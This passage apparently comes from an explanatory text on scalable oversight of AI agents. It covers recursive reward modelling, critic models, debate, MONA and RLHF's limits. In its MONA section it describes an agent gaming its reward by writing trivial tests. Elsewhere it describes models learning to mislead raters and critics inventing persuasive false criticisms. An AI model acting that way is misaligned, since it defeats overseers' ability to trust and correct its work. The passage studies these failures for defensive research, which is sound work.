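When nobody can judge the whole job, people may still be able to judge its parts. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based their proposal, *recursive reward modelling*, on this idea. For the database, it would work roughly like this.

1. Choose smaller tasks that would help someone judge a run, such as counting lost records, testing the site under heavy traffic and reviewing password storage.
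2. Train an assistant for each, using a reward model fitted to people's judgements of that smaller task.
3. Let raters use the assistants when they compare complete runs, and train the main agent on their answers.
4. If one of the smaller tasks is itself too hard to judge, split it in the same way.

The proposal included no experiments. The best-known test of a related idea is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. Their model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Raters judged each summary against the text it was based on, so they could supply training labels without reading the whole book.

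People who had read the books then rated the final summaries. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored 5 out of 7. Most scored lower, and many read like lists of events that didn't show how the story fitted together.

That weakness illustrates the main objection to splitting tasks, which is that a fault may lie in how the parts combine. Suppose one part of the database move writes 3 April as 03/04, and another reads that as March 4. Each part works when tested alone, but together they change the date. Raters therefore need to check how the parts fit together, which may be as hard as the original problem. Errors in judging the parts also accumulate. If raters judge each of 20 parts correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they judge all 20 correctly only 36% of the time.

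### Giving raters a critic

An AI critic can read a run before the rater does and list possible faults, with a pointer to the evidence for each. The rater checks the list, then votes. Developers can train the critic by rewarding it for listing faults that people confirm.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw critiques written by a model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critic models on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

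The main objection is that a critic can mislead raters too. If its reward depends on convincing them, it may learn to make persuasive but false criticisms of sound work. A critic can also miss the same faults as the agent, especially if both come from the same model. The monitor that Li and colleagues developed in 2026 uses a separate verifier to address false criticisms, but the verifier can only check the claims it receives, so it can't catch faults the monitor missed.

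Another approach is to have two models argue for opposite answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Human judges who couldn't read the passage chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

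Wen and colleagues found the opposite for a single model arguing for its own answer. Their task-specific reward model used human judgements from Khan and colleagues' work. The results may differ because a debater has an opponent who gains by exposing false claims. However, Khan and colleagues' judges could also see which quotations came from the passage, and one of the two answers was always right. When agents compare two database designs, there may be no text they can quote to settle which will be easier to maintain in five years.

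### Approving each step without training on what follows

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive later. This lets an agent learn useful plans, but also plans in which an early step sets up a later trick that nobody notices. *MONA* (2025) removes the incentive for such plans. At each step t, training maximises only

$$r^I_t+r^A_t$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. No later reward is added. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the agent's training ignores the future while the overseer considers it.

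Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes. In this invented example, the program passes 40% of the time with demanding tests and 100% of the time with trivial ones.

| Tests the agent writes | Ordinary credit for writing them | Overseer's approval under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the later reward gives the agent no reason to make the tests easy, so it writes demanding ones. In the paper's experiments on a task of this kind, ordinary training produced overly easy tests and MONA avoided them.

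The overseer must set the approval without seeing how the run turned out, because approval that rose whenever the program passed would reintroduce the later reward. A developer could fit a reward model to people's comparisons of alternative next steps and use it to supply r^A.

The main objection is that the agent's planning can then be only as good as the overseer's foresight. If the overseer of the table-clearing robot doesn't realise that a pile of glasses will collapse, the robot earns approval for piling them up. The collapse three minutes later doesn't reduce that approval, whereas an ordinary agent would learn from the collapse to stop piling glasses. The overseer may also reject a good move because its benefit isn't obvious.

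*MONA* acknowledges that agents can still exploit errors within a single step, but considers these exploits easier to address than ones spread over many steps. Even a single step can be hard to judge, however. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, each argument or program was one complete output, so ignoring later rewards would not have made the output less misleading.

MONA and *RLHS* therefore address different failures. MONA's restriction is useful when people can recognise a sensible step but might miss a scheme that unfolds over many steps. *RLHS* tries to give people information about the outcome, which they need when a step looks sensible but turns out badly.

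### Can assisted comparison keep up with harder tasks?

Leike, Krueger and colleagues based recursive reward modelling on the assumption that judging is easier than doing for many tasks. An input that makes a program fail may take hours to find, but a rater can confirm the failure in seconds. On this view, raters can still compare the work of more capable agents because the raters' AI assistants improve along with the agents. The debate results and the better bug detection with critics support this view. The research study also supports it to some extent, since the original authors could tell that the agents' papers weren't good enough even though the agents couldn't write better ones.

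Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) are less hopeful in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They think developers can reduce carelessness and missing information with better practice, but they call it a fundamental limitation that people can't judge difficult tasks well and that models can learn to mislead them. On this view, errors don't average out, because training reinforces behaviour that benefits from raters' consistent mistakes. Wen and colleagues' results fit this account. According to the 2026 work on biased AI judges discussed earlier, choosing informative pairs can concentrate such errors, so replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem.

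The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the answer depends on whether someone can show the rater the fault. A critic can demonstrate that a program fails on a particular input, or that 300 records are missing, and even a rater misled by the tidy log can then correct the vote. A poorly chosen research question may be harder to demonstrate so simply. Specialists can still judge it, but they are few and each judgement takes a long time. The optimistic view is therefore well supported for faults that are hard to find but easy to confirm, and much less so for faults that remain a matter of judgement after someone has pointed them out.

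A developer could test this by giving raters pairs with known answers at several levels of difficulty, with and without assistance. If assisted raters fall below 50% on some kind of pair, collecting more of their votes on it will do harm. Known answers are hard to get for work that even experts struggle to judge. Developers can plant faults in sound work, but planted faults may be easier to detect than those that training produces. Earlier researchers used a detector based on a model's internal activity on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, and it separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly (99.3%, where guessing gives 50%). Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on programs from their own training, and it did little better than guessing.
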